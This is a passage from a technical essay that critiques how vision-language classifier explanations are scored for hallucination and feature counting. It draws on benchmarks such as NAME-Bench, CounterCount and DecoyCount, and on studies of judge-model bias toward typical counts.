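The rubric has no rule for explanations without claims, but the wording of its levels implies that they should get a 5. Qwen3 VL 8B's axioms averaged only 4.16, though many were probably close to empty. Some may have named false features, or the judge may sometimes have treated an empty symbol as a claim it couldn't verify.

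### Checking an explanation question by question

One alternative is to write the claims down and check them separately. *Believing without Seeing* does this for visual question answering with a score called visual fidelity, the companion to the contrastiveness score described earlier.

The procedure has three steps. A language model (GPT-4o) reads the original question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image. It writes yes/no questions about the visual details that the explanation mentions, phrased so that "yes" confirms the detail. A verifier, which is a model that can see the image (by default GPT-4o again), then answers each question in one word. The score is the share of questions answered "yes". If there are K questions,

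$$\text{visual fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of questions answered "yes"}}{K}$$

The prompt for the question writer includes an example in which someone wears a helmet "for safety", and the explanation mentions a bicycle and a busy city street. "Is the street in the image busy with traffic?" is a good question, but asking whether the rider is worried about head injuries is not, because a photograph can't answer it. The prompt also rules out two questions about the same detail and any question that only asks whether the original answer was right.

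The method carries over to the six-petalled flower without much trouble. Suppose the classifier writes, "The flower has five white petals with pointed tips around an orange centre." This makes four claims:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the flower have five petals? | No |
| Are the petals white? | Yes |
| Do the petals have pointed tips? | Yes |
| Is the centre orange? | Yes |

Visual fidelity is 3/4, or 0.75. Under the rubric of Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues, the same explanation contains one hallucination and gets a 4 (the wrong number also lowers its score under concept counting). If the classifier added four more true claims, visual fidelity would rise to 7/8, or about 0.88, but the rubric score would still be 4. A long explanation can therefore dilute a false claim under visual fidelity, which is a drawback when that claim decides between two species.

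The share also depends on how the first model divides the text. If it merged three of the claims into "Does the flower have five white petals with pointed tips?", the answers would be one "no" and one "yes", and the score would drop to 0.5 for the same explanation.

Visual fidelity is no better than the rubric at detecting that a text says little. In one published example, a model asked what colour some pants are answers "pink" and explains only that the man is wearing pink pajamas, an unusual choice for a casual setting. This explanation scores 1.0 for visual fidelity and 0.07 for contrastiveness. If an explanation mentions no visual details, there are no questions, so the formula is undefined. The experts who checked the method were told to give such an explanation a 0. An axiom full of placeholders could therefore receive the top score from a literal reader of the rubric, the bottom score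 from these experts, and no score from the formula.

### How well the questions work

Three experts checked the 210 questions that GPT-4o had written for 100 explanations from two datasets, along with the verifier's answers. They found that 95.2% of the questions were correctly grounded in the explanation and the image. Among questions that could be answered from the image, they found that 95.0% of the verifier's answers were correct.

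These figures are good for single questions, but an explanation that produces several questions gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets all four flower questions right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The explanations in the check produced about two questions each, and with two questions, one wrong answer moves the score by half its range.

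The check also misses any claim that the first model generates no question about. If an explanation makes four claims and the model generates questions about only three, both percentages can be perfect even though the fourth claim was never checked.

A separate check compared the final score with human verdicts on 100 examples. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, marked each explanation 0 or 1. The researchers turned visual fidelity into the same form by counting any score of at least 0.5 as a 1. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

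$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of examples on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a 1. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. κ was 0.68 between the experts, and 0.51 and 0.49 between the automated score and the experts.

The automated score is clearly better than chance and clearly worse than a second expert, but the comparison probably put it at an unnecessary disadvantage. The experts had to give a 0 if any detail was wrong, whereas the automated score became a 1 if at least half the details were right. The flower explanation, which scored 0.75, would get a 1 from the method and a 0 from a careful expert, even though both had identified the same wrong petal count. Counting only a perfect visual fidelity score as a 1 would have matched the experts'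 rule more closely.

GPT-4o was also one of the three models whose explanations the researchers scored, so it sometimes verified its own explanations and may have repeated its own misreadings of the images. The researchers also tried two smaller open models in its place. With all three verifiers, explanations of correct answers had higher average visual fidelity than explanations of wrong ones, by 0.109 with GPT-4o, 0.061 with Gemma-3n-E4B and 0.154 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Because the size of the gap depends on the verifier, scores from different verifiers shouldn't be compared with each other.

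All of this evidence comes from visual question answering. I expect a verifier to do about as well on the colour of a petal as on the colour of a shirt, but the features that separate similar species or breeds can be much subtler, and we can't infer from the 95.0% how well it would do on those.

### Naming an object and claiming that it is there

Visual fidelity needs a language model to work out what an explanation claims, but CHAIR, the caption measure from 2018, skips that step. According to *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026), CHAIR searches a caption for words that refer to a fixed set of object categories, including synonyms, and matches them to the objects that people have annotated in the image or named in reference captions. An object that appears in the caption but in neither source counts as a hallucination.

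Suppose a photograph with no people in it has the caption "A dog lies under a bench for people to sit on". CHAIR finds three objects in the caption, and only the dog and the bench match the annotations, so the hallucination rate is 1/3. But the word "people" only describes what the bench is for, and the caption contains no claim that anyone is there.

Hsu and colleagues call such mentions non-assertive and distinguish four kinds:

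| Kind | Example | Role of the object in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | What something else is for |
| Depictive | "a painting of a ship" | Only a picture, logo or word |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | Something the caption denies |
| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | Something the caption is unsure about |

To find out how often these cause trouble, they built NAME-Bench, a set of 25,497 object mentions from captions that five vision-language models wrote for everyday photographs. GPT-4o was given each caption without the image and labelled whether it asserted that the object was present. Existing annotations of the photographs showed whether the object was there. A mention is a hallucination only if the caption asserts that the object is present and it is absent. Two people relabelled 250 of the mentions, and their labels matched GPT-4o's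 90.9% of the time on average.

Hsu and colleagues then tested twelve hallucination detectors, which score each mention, mostly from internal signals such as a model's attention or its uncertainty about the next word. They set every detector to flag 10% of the mentions that were asserted and correct. At that setting, the detectors flagged 14% to 80% of non-assertive mentions, depending on the detector and the captioning model. One further detector, HALP, flagged only 11% to 22%, but it gives every mention in a caption the same score, so it can't distinguish asserted mentions from non-assertive ones either.

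CHAIR counted 46% to 54% of non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. It accepts any object that appears in the annotations or reference captions, so it accepted the rest without recognizing that they were non-assertive. THRONE, a 2024 measure in which language models judge whether a caption implies that an object is present, did no better overall, at 48% to 55%. It counted only 0% to 14% of denials as hallucinations, compared with 30% to 68% for CHAIR, but it did worse on depictions, counting 58% to 66% compared with CHAIR's 36% to 52%. Having a language model read the caption therefore solves denials, the easiest part of the problem, but the measure can still treat a painted ship as a claim that a real ship is present.

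Non-assertive mentions are rare in ordinary captions. They made up 1.3% of object mentions from the older LLaVA-1.5 and 4.2% to 5.0% from four newer models. But the newer models hallucinated in only 5.7% to 8.9% of their asserted mentions, compared with 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5. As a result, non-assertive mentions account for 28% to 37% of what CHAIR counts as hallucination in the newer models, and only about 2% in LLaVA-1.5. As models get better at describing images, a larger share of their measured hallucination rate may be an artefact. A developer could also lower that rate by training a model to stop writing "possibly", without improving its visual recognition.

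Hedges are the most debatable of the four kinds, since "possibly a bird" could count as a weak claim that there is a bird. Hsu and colleagues accept that whether to count hedges as claims is a matter of convention. When they did count them, the five trained detectors still flagged 29% to 58% of the remaining non-assertive mentions in the newer models' captions, so the main finding doesn't depend on this choice.

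The benchmark covers 80 everyday object categories and no attributes, which limits its use for flowers and cat breeds. Captions also contain many false claims that aren't about objects. *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026) sorts caption errors into types that include attributes, colours, locations, actions, sizes and quantities. Most claims in an explanation about a flower fall under one of these types.

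### Denials in classification explanations

Explanations of a class label are likely to contain more non-assertive language than captions do. A caption only has to describe the picture, but an explanation has to say why one label fits better than another, and a natural way to do that is to deny a feature or contrast two classes. For example, a classifier choosing between a plain cat breed and a striped one might output, "The cat has no stripes, unlike the other breed." This sentence mentions stripes without claiming that the cat has any.

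An explanation that says a cat has no stripes makes a claim that can be false. In NAME-Bench, "no people are visible" counts as non-assertive even if the photograph is full of people, and a detector is not supposed to flag it. This makes sense for a benchmark of invented objects, but for classification it would be a mistake to ignore false denials, because the absence of stripes may be the whole reason for the label.

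The methods described so far disagree about the words "no stripes":

| Cat in the photograph | Rubric, checking concepts | Rubric, checking claims | Visual fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Hallucination | True | Not checked |
| Striped | No hallucination | Hallucination | Not checked |

Checking concepts penalises true denials and passes false ones. CHAIR does the same with objects, so if an image contains cars, it counts the mention of cars in "no cars" as correct. Visual fidelity doesn't penalise true denials, but only because its prompt tells the question writer to skip anything that the explanation describes as absent. An explanation could therefore include any number of false denials without lowering its score.

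The obvious fix is to generate questions from denials too, such as "Is the cat's coat free of stripes?" Someone would have to test whether verifiers answer these as reliably as they answer questions about things that are present.

The scores for the rules format offer some evidence of how the judge in the 2026 study applied its rubric. Because the format requires rules for every candidate class, a good set of rules for a photograph of a plain cat would still contain "IF coat = striped THEN breed B". If the judge had required every named feature to be visible, nearly every set of rules would have contained at least one hallucination and scored 4 or lower, but the average was 4.77. The judge must usually have treated a feature in a rule for another class as a condition, not a claim about the query image. It may or may not have handled denials in prose as accurately, since no IF marks the difference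 there.

### Comparisons with images the rater cannot see

The second half of the cat sentence, "unlike the other breed", is a claim about the labelled support images, which the judge doesn't receive. The classifier was instructed to compare the query image with those images, so phrases like this are expected.

A judge without the support images can accept the comparison without checking it, rely on prior knowledge of the breed, or count the comparison as a hallucination because the query image doesn't confirm it. The last option follows the rubric most literally, but it would penalise a true statement. The researchers who rated a sample of explanations by hand could open the support images in a panel below the text, so a person and the judge could give the same sentence different scores without either making a mistake. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found that access to the support images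 affects how a judge model ranks explanations on this criterion.

Splitting the sentence helps. A rater can check "The cat has no stripes" against the query image and "The other breed has stripes" against the support images, or set the second claim aside if they don't have those images. Similarly, the experts in *Believing without Seeing* assessed the verifier's answers only for questions that could be answered from the image. A scale from 1 to 5 has no option for "can't tell", so a judge that lacks the evidence still has to give a score.

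The earlier claim that the petals are "broader" than those of the other flowers can't be split this way, because no fixed width makes a petal broad. The only fair options are to show the rater the support images or leave the claim out of the score.

### Inferences from what is visible

An explanation might also say, "The petals are drooping, so the flower is past its best." The drooping is visible, and a reasonable person could conclude from it that the flower is past its best. Whether the sentence contains a hallucination depends on whether the rater checks only the evidence or also the conclusion.

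*Believing without Seeing* mostly checks the visual evidence in an explanation rather than the inferences drawn from it. Its question writer must avoid questions that rely on inference, and its experts were told to pass an explanation with faulty logic as long as the visual details were right. But evidence and inference are hard to separate, even in the earlier example of the photograph wrongly placed at noon. The paper treats the statement that the shadows suggest a high sun as an inaccurate detail, and the explanation gets a visual fidelity of only 0.50. Yet a viewer has to infer the sun's height from the shadows.

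I think the paper is right to penalise that statement, because the shadows in the picture support a different conclusion. A workable rule would count an inference as a hallucination if the image contradicts it or offers no evidence for it. Under that rule, "past its best" would be acceptable because the petals are drooping, but "this fragrant flower" would be a hallucination because a photograph offers no evidence of scent. If the image supports an inference only weakly, the fault belongs under logical coherence, which Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues rate separately.

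The class label is an inference from visible evidence, and a wrong label can affect the hallucination score even when the instructions exclude it. In another example from *Believing without Seeing*, a model has to say what is in a bottle and answers "spices", but the bottle contains bacon bits. Its explanation describes a person holding "the bottle of spices" and gets a visual fidelity of 0.5. The explanation mentions few other visible details, so the question that failed was probably about the spices.

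An image classifier can produce the same problem with "The Siamese cat has blue eyes" if the cat has blue eyes but is another breed. The claim about the eyes is true, so a rater who marks a hallucination is penalizing the wrong breed label. Replacing "The Siamese cat" with "The cat" before scoring would prevent this, much as the contrastiveness score masks the possible answers.

### Descriptions that are too general to be false

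"The flower has several petals and a coloured centre" is true of species A, species B and most other flowers. It is a poor explanation, but it contains no hallucination and should get a 5 for hallucination. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues score vagueness separately, under specificity, which rates the share of an explanation's features that are precise and concrete. A rater who also lowers the hallucination score for vagueness penalises the same fault twice.

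People may not find it easy to keep the two apart. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 participants to rate a simulated AI that labelled railway scenes as dangerous or not dangerous. The explanations were pictures, not text: with each decision came five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had seen in the scene. Müller varied how well the snippets matched it. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, the five types of explanation and their average ratings across all scenes, out of 100, were:

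| Type | What the snippets showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various positions relative to tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People with similar clothing | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalisations lower than precise snippets and not significantly differently from wrong actions. Müller had expected generalisations to do as well as the precise snippets and better than the wrong actions. Someone on the tracks is in danger whether walking or standing, so an AI that ignores the difference has arguably understood the scene. Participants reacted much more strongly when the snippets lost the person's relation to the tracks, which is what makes the scene dangerous.

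If people rate written explanations in the same way, they might mark down "several petals" about as much as "five petals" for a flower that has six. They might also forgive a false claim about a feature they consider unimportant. Forgiving such claims would damage a hallucination score more, because the score would then partly measure how much the rater cares about each feature.

This experiment provides only indirect evidence about written explanations. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, not whether a description was true. They also had to work out the general idea from five different pictures, and some may have missed it, since only about 37% of the labels they wrote for generalised snippets mentioned an action. Others complained that the snippets were too varied. A sentence such as "there is a person on the tracks" makes its level of generality explicit, and Müller suggests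 that adding such a phrase might change how people react. A practical precaution would be to show raters two examples before they start, with "several petals" marked as vague but true and "five petals" marked as false.

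## Counting features correctly

Numbers should be the easiest part of an explanation to check, because two people can disagree about whether a petal is pointed but should agree on whether there are six. For concept counting, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues turn the share of correctly counted features into a score as follows:

| Score | Countable features counted correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1–33% |
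| 3 | 34–66% |
| 4 | 67–99% |
| 5 | 100% |

The judge model's average scores are high:

| Model | Prose | Feature list | Rules | Logic axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.77 | 4.63 | 4.51 | 4.39 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.63 | 4.88 | 4.61 | 4.50 |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 4.77 | 4.76 | 4.38 | 3.97 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 4.56 | 4.47 | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| All four | 4.68 | 4.68 | 4.37 | 4.20 |

All four models scored lower with rules than with feature lists. The rules format requires a value for every feature, which encourages models to give numbers ("petal number: 6") that prose can avoid and that may be wrong. It also produces numbers for the rival classes, which the judge can't check without the support images. Either could explain the drop, but so could a more basic problem with the rubric, which doesn't define the total used to calculate its percentages.

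### Whether a miscount is a hallucination

According to a note in the rubric, concept counting differs from the hallucination criterion because it covers errors such as giving a flower five petals when the image shows six. This distinction holds only if the rater judges hallucination by whether the concepts in the text are visible, since the image does contain petals. A rater who checks whether the claims are true will penalise "five petals" under both criteria.

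The double penalty also makes a wrong number lose more points than a wrong colour. If an explanation's only error is the number in "five petals", and it contains no other numbers, it gets a 4 for hallucination and a 1 for concept counting, losing five points across the two scales. If the number were right and the colour wrong ("six yellow petals"), the explanation would lose one point. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues report their nine scores separately, so this doesn't distort their tables, but anyone who averaged the nine into a single mark would unintentionally penalise number errors far more than colour errors.

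*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies hallucinations in a way that avoids the problem. It uses 20,000 texts about images, some written by models and some by people who made mistakes on purpose. Annotators marked the faulty words and gave them one of five labels: invention (something that isn't in the image), mischaracterization (something that is there but wrongly described), misread text, miscounting, and other. Miscounting therefore counts as hallucination, but of a different kind from getting a colour wrong. The word "five" would get one label and count as one error.

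Raters of classification explanations could do the same by scoring wrong numbers under concept counting and leaving them out of the hallucination score.

### The missing denominator

Under the rubric, the aim of concept counting is an explanation that "accurately quantifies the exact number of relevant concepts present in the image". This suggests that a rater should list the countable things in the image and check how many the text counts correctly. But the rater is also supposed to penalise discrepancies between the stated and actual counts, which suggests starting from the numbers in the text.

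Suppose a photograph shows a flower with six petals, four leaves and one bud, and the rater regards these as the three countable features. The two readings give these scores:

| Explanation | Numbers in the text | Score | Countable features in the image | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Six white petals" | 1 of 1 correct | 5 | 1 of 3 | 2 or 3 |
| "Six white petals and four leaves" | 2 of 2 correct | 5 | 2 of 3 | 3 or 4 |
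| "Six white petals and five leaves" | 1 of 2 correct | 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 or 3 |
| "Five white petals" | 0 of 1 correct | 1 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| "White petals around an orange centre" | 0 of 0 | Undefined | 0 of 3 | 1 |

The scores are given as "2 or 3" and "3 or 4" because one third (33.3%) falls in the gap between 33% and 34%, and two thirds (66.7%) falls in the gap between 66% and 67%. Rounding to the nearest whole percent would give scores of 2 and 4, and rounding down would give 2 and 3, but the rubric doesn't specify either. This ambiguity matters because having three countable features is not unusual.

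Having few countable features also limits the possible scores. With one feature, an explanation can only score 1 or 5. With two, it can also score 3. A 2 or a 4 requires at least three features, and a short explanation of a flower will rarely contain three numbers. So if raters take the countable features from the text, the five-point scale will mostly work as pass or fail. The scoring is also strict, since "five petals" and "fifty petals" are equally wrong for a flower that has six.

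The last row of the table matters most. An explanation without numbers contains no correct or incorrect counts, so the share is 0/0. The sensible answer would be "not applicable", but the judge must return a whole number from 1 to 5, and the people who rated a sample had the same five options. A rater will give a 5 if they treat the absence of counts as flawless, or a 1 if they treat it as a failure to count.

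The averages suggest that the judge usually doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving things uncounted. Qwen3 VL 8B's axioms are the best evidence, because their average of 1.06 for textual groundedness means that they named almost nothing in the image. If the judge had looked for countable things in the image and checked whether the text counted them, these axioms should also have scored close to 1 for concept counting, but they averaged 3.97. The averages of 4.68 for prose and feature lists are further evidence, since the prompts for both formats ask for brevity, and a brief explanation is unlikely to count everything countable. But 3.97 is well below 5, so the judge seems to have been inconsistent. If it had given these axioms only 1s and 5s, about a quarter would have been 1s.

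A high average may therefore mean that the models count well or that they seldom give numbers. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues don't report how many explanations contain a number, which would help to distinguish the two possibilities. The averages by dataset don't distinguish them either. Photographs of cats and dogs had the highest average, 4.76, perhaps because explanations about breeds tend to mention coats and ears without counting anything.

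Concept counting overlaps with the other criteria whether raters start from the text or from the image. If they start from the text, it is a kind of precision, and every wrong number is also a false claim. Starting from the image makes it a kind of recall, and every uncounted feature is arguably an omission, which textual groundedness already penalises. Starting from the text seems preferable, as long as raters can mark explanations "not applicable" and the results include how many were marked this way. Without these safeguards, a model could get a perfect score by replacing "six petals" with "several petals".

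This still leaves some judgment calls. "A pair of ears" states that there are two, while "a striped tail" only implies that there is one. Raters would need to know whether to score implied numbers, because almost any singular noun implies one of something. If they did score them, most explanations would get many trivial successes, and a wrong petal number would hardly lower the share of correct numbers.

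### Hidden petals and uncountable textures

A photograph of a six-petalled flower turned sideways may show only four petals. The rubric refers to elements "visible in the image", so the correct number is four. But "The flower has four petals" would mislead a reader who wants to identify the species, and a botanist would probably prefer six. "Four petals are visible" meets the rubric without misleading the reader. A rater could reasonably require that wording, or accept "at least four", but would have to decide this before scoring.

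The difference in wording also affects models. In *DecoyCount*, a set of difficult counting questions, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that changing "are there" to "are visible" shifted one model's accuracy by 6.69 percentage points. Their work also suggests that the true number is less obvious than it seems. Annotators entered counts for an initial 2,100 questions. Reviewers then removed items that were ambiguous or had too much of the object hidden, and corrected 121 of the counts. Those images had been chosen for counting, unlike the photographs in a flower dataset.

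What counts as one unit can also be unclear. Strictly, a lily has three petals and three sepals that look like petals, so "three petals" and "six petals" are both defensible.

Textures are harder still, because many have no countable parts. Nobody can count the wrinkles in a crumpled sheet, because it isn't clear where one ends and the next begins. A dotted fabric has separate dots, but there may be hundreds, and the photograph cuts some off at the edge. The number of dots also doesn't affect whether "dotted" is the right label.

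For the crumpled sheet, the share is undefined (0/0) even if the rater starts from the image. Yet textures averaged 4.36, the same as flowers, which have petals the judge can count, so the two averages can't mean the same thing. Unsurprisingly, concept counting had the lowest agreement of the nine criteria, both between the judge and people and between two judge models.

### Why models miscount familiar things

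A clearer rubric would not make the models count better. With familiar objects, they tend to give the usual number of parts instead of the number in the image. For example, a model shown a dog with five legs will often answer "four".

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models' counting with slightly altered pictures of well-known things, such as birds with three legs, a striped shoe logo with an extra stripe, and chessboards with an extra row. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, always gave the right number for the unaltered versions. On the altered versions, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and about 76% of answers matched the correct number for the original.

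That 17.05% is an average over seven tasks, although it is usually described as counting accuracy. One task consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, which the models answered correctly about half the time. The average for the other six is about 11%, and accuracy for animals with an extra leg was 2.12%.

These errors could occur because the models don't detect the legs correctly or because they rely on what the animal normally looks like. Vo and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model to use. The classifier recovered the number of legs 95.26% of the time, so the encoders' output contained this information, but it didn't determine the models' answers. Removing the background from the images also raised the models' accuracy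 by 21 percentage points, to about 38%.

However, people's accuracy on the task ranged from about 45% to 96% under time pressure, so some of the failures may be due to difficult images.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly small numbers and pairs every altered image with an ordinary one. The two images in each of its 554 pairs differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears or a car's wheels. Majority votes of 25 people were right on 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones, though majority votes hide individual mistakes. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

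The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up about 77% of their errors. If the only problem were that they couldn't count, their errors should have been spread more evenly across the wrong numbers. Difficulty with counting also plays some part, since accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more, and many flowers have more than seven petals.

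Alzahrani and colleagues also tried to find out what makes models give the usual number. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the name isn't responsible. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted, which makes the animal harder to recognise, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. So did warning the model that some images had been altered and telling it to count only what was there. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering added 3.8 points. None of these changes came close to closing the gap.

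Missing parts are harder for the models than extra ones. The models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when Alzahrani and colleagues had removed something, such as a leg, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers had added something. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied only removals in *MissingBench-Verified*. They erased a part, such as an aeroplane's engines, from each of 118 photographs and asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models reported the part as visible at least 93% of the time on the original photographs, but answered "not visible" on the edited ones only 44.1% to 75.4% of the time, depending on the model.

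Guo and colleagues then gave the models the result of a simulated object detector, which always reported that it hadn't found the part. When the models received this result after their first answer and had to answer again, only two of the ten scored above 75%. The dataset is small, and they present it to show that the problem exists, not to measure how common it is. It also tests whether a part is present rather than how many there are, but a missing part is a count of zero, and the results agree with those for removals in CounterCount.

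A 5 for concept counting doesn't establish that the classifier counted the features, because on an ordinary image a model that remembers the usual number gives the same answer as one that counts. If a species nearly always has six petals, "six petals" will nearly always be right. The difference appears only with an unusual specimen, such as a flower that has lost a petal or a cat with three legs, which is also when a reader most needs the explanation to describe the particular image. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy of the sixteen models on ordinary images, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones.

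### Newer models and example images

Most of these models have since been superseded, but DecoyCount, from October 2026, tests newer ones. Each of its 1,586 images contains a trap that suggests a specific wrong number. A pack of six bottles might have "24" printed on it, for instance, or a mirror might double the number of apples. One of the seven kinds of trap relies on how many of something there usually are. GPT-6 Astra was right 43.1% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 32.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 25.1%.

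These figures exaggerate the problem, because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that three slightly older models had all got wrong. The figures also combine all seven kinds of trap, so they aren't comparable with the 49.5% in CounterCount. They do show that newer models still fall for many of the same traps. GPT-6 Astra gave one of the predicted wrong numbers 40.2% of the time, nearly as often as the right one. A hint about the rule, such as not to count reflections, raised its accuracy to 65.2%, so it could count many of these objects correctly but didn't do so without the hint.

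Example images may help more than hints. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models up to 32 pictures of ordinary and altered animals, each paired with the correct leg count, before asking about a new picture. With sixteen examples, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy rose by 32.6 points on altered animals but fell by 7 points on ordinary ones. Vo and colleagues had found that examples didn't help the models of 2025, so the benefit may depend on the model or the choice of examples.

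In their 2026 study of explanations, Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues found no effect on concept counting when they increased the support images from one to five per class. The images came with class names, not petal numbers, so they didn't indicate that the task was to count, which may explain the result.

### Whether a judge would notice

The judge that scores the explanations is also a vision-language model, and it may share the classifier's bias toward typical counts. Suppose a species normally has five petals, but the flower in the photograph has six. If the classifier writes "five petals" and the judge also defaults to five, the judge will give the explanation a 5 for concept counting. If another classifier correctly writes "six petals", the judge may give it a 1. The average score would then be too high for models that rely on the typical count and too low for models that count the petals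 in the photograph.

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but there are three pieces of indirect evidence. The closest is a yes/no question that Vo and colleagues asked about their altered images, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for an animal with five. This resembles a judge's task because the model only has to check a number it is given. The five models were right 100% of the time on the original images but 25.11% of the time on the altered ones, where they accepted the usual number about three times out of four.

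The visual fidelity score, described earlier, would rely on a verifier's answer to almost the same question, "Does the flower have five petals?" Experts found that verifier to be 95.0% accurate on ordinary questions about images, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on unusual ones.

The second piece of evidence is about judges, but not about usual numbers. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) took correct responses to questions about images and changed visual details in the responses, such as a colour, a number or a position, while leaving the reasoning intact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the original response 30.5% of the time. In roughly half of these failures, it also answered wrongly when asked about the image directly, so it had misread the image. In the rest, it answered the direct question correctly but still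 didn't mark the false response down, so a judge that can count the petals may still approve the wrong number.

This is an older and fairly small model. Park and colleagues show that training on examples of this kind helps: it lowered the error rate of a different judge of the same size from 23.5% to 14.3%.

The third is that a plausible explanation can make judges more lenient. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 judge models assess answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation attached. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without a justification and 29.7% with an ordinary one. They also rejected fewer correct answers, so the justifications made them more willing to accept answers in general, but not clearly worse at telling right from wrong. The effect depends on the judge, as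 two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw a justification. A judge that scores explanations has to read them, so it may be swayed by a plausible claim such as "five petals, typical of this species".

CounterCount's image pairs already come with the true number and the usual one, so a direct test would be easy. Someone could write two short explanations for each altered image, identical except for the number, and have the judge score both for concept counting. A judge that counts would give the explanation with the true number a 5 and the one with the usual number a 1. The same test on the ordinary images would show whether the judge can apply the criterion at all.

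If the judge failed, using a separate model to count looks more promising than telling the judge to work out the answer before reading the explanation. Cai and colleagues found that this instruction gave limited and inconsistent protection. Vo and colleagues found that models trained specifically to count averaged 36.02% accuracy on their altered images, about twice that of the general models. That is still far too low to trust on unusual specimens, so a person should count the petals on those.

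## The rating scales and what they can distinguish

Even a judge that detected every omission, false claim and miscount would still have to turn them into a score, and the same explanation can get very different scores on two reasonable scales.

Suppose species A has six petals, and species B has five but is otherwise identical. A photograph shows species A, and the classifier picks the right label but gives this explanation: "The flower has five white petals with pointed tips around an orange centre, a green stem and narrow leaves. A bee is resting on a petal, and a bud, a clay pot and a lawn are visible." Of the ten claims in the explanation, only the number of petals is false, but it is also the only one that bears on the choice of species.

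Another explanation is identical except that it gives the right number of petals and calls the clay pot metal. Nine of its ten claims are also true, but its mistake is harmless.

| Scale | Wrong petal number | Wrong pot |
|---|---|---|
| Five worded levels, if the rater counts errors | 4 | 4 |
| Five worded levels, if the rater weighs errors | 1 or 2 | 4 |
| Percentage band for true claims | 4 (90%) | 4 (90%) |
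| Continuous share of true claims | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Graded yes/no: does it justify the label? | No or weak no (0 or 0.33) | Yes or weak yes (1 or 0.67) |
| Choice between the two | Loses | Wins |

Any scale that only counts claims gives both explanations the same score. The other scales give them different scores, but only because the rater decides how much each error matters, and raters may disagree about that.

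### Worded levels

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues' rubric rates omissions and hallucinations as "severe" (1), "major" (2), "few" (3), "one" (4) or none (5). This scale works when the number and severity of errors rise together. One trivial error scores 4, a handful of trivial errors scores 3, and a text full of grave errors scores 1.

Other combinations of number and seriousness are hard to score. Eight trivial errors are more than a few, but none is major. One grave error is a 4 by number and a 1 or 2 by seriousness, and readers can't tell from the score which criterion the judge used. The rubric also doesn't define the difference between "major" and "severe".

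The levels don't account for the length of an explanation either. An explanation whose only claim is false contains one hallucination, so a rater who counts errors gives it a 4. An explanation with thirty claims, three of them false, gets a 3 even though 90% of its claims are true. Omission scores have the same problem, because missing one of two key concepts scores higher than missing three of thirty.

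Some of the rubric's other worded scales are more consistent. The logical coherence scale runs from disconnected clauses at 1, through "severe logical errors" and "some logical issues", to a minor error and then none at 5, so an explanation with one severe error fits at 2. The conciseness scale is more awkward because it gives a 4 if one sentence can be removed without losing meaning, which makes little sense for a one-sentence explanation or a list of noun phrases.

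Raters could avoid most of this by recording separately how many claims are false and whether any false claim affects the choice of label.

### Percentage bands and continuous shares

Percentage bands do allow for length. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues use them for concept counting (where the bands have small gaps between them), specificity, local discriminativeness and instruction following. If a rater applied the same bands to the truth of ten claims, the scores would be:

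| True claims out of ten | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1–3 | 2 |
| 4–6 | 3 |
| 7–9 | 4 |
| 10 | 5 |

The first false claim lowers the rating by a whole level, and the next two don't lower it further. That may be reasonable if a perfect explanation is worth much more than a nearly perfect one, but it can distort comparisons between models. Suppose each explanation makes ten claims. A model that always gets nine right averages 4.0, and 90% of its claims are true. A model that gets all ten right half the time and seven right the other half averages 4.5, even though only 85% of its claims are true.

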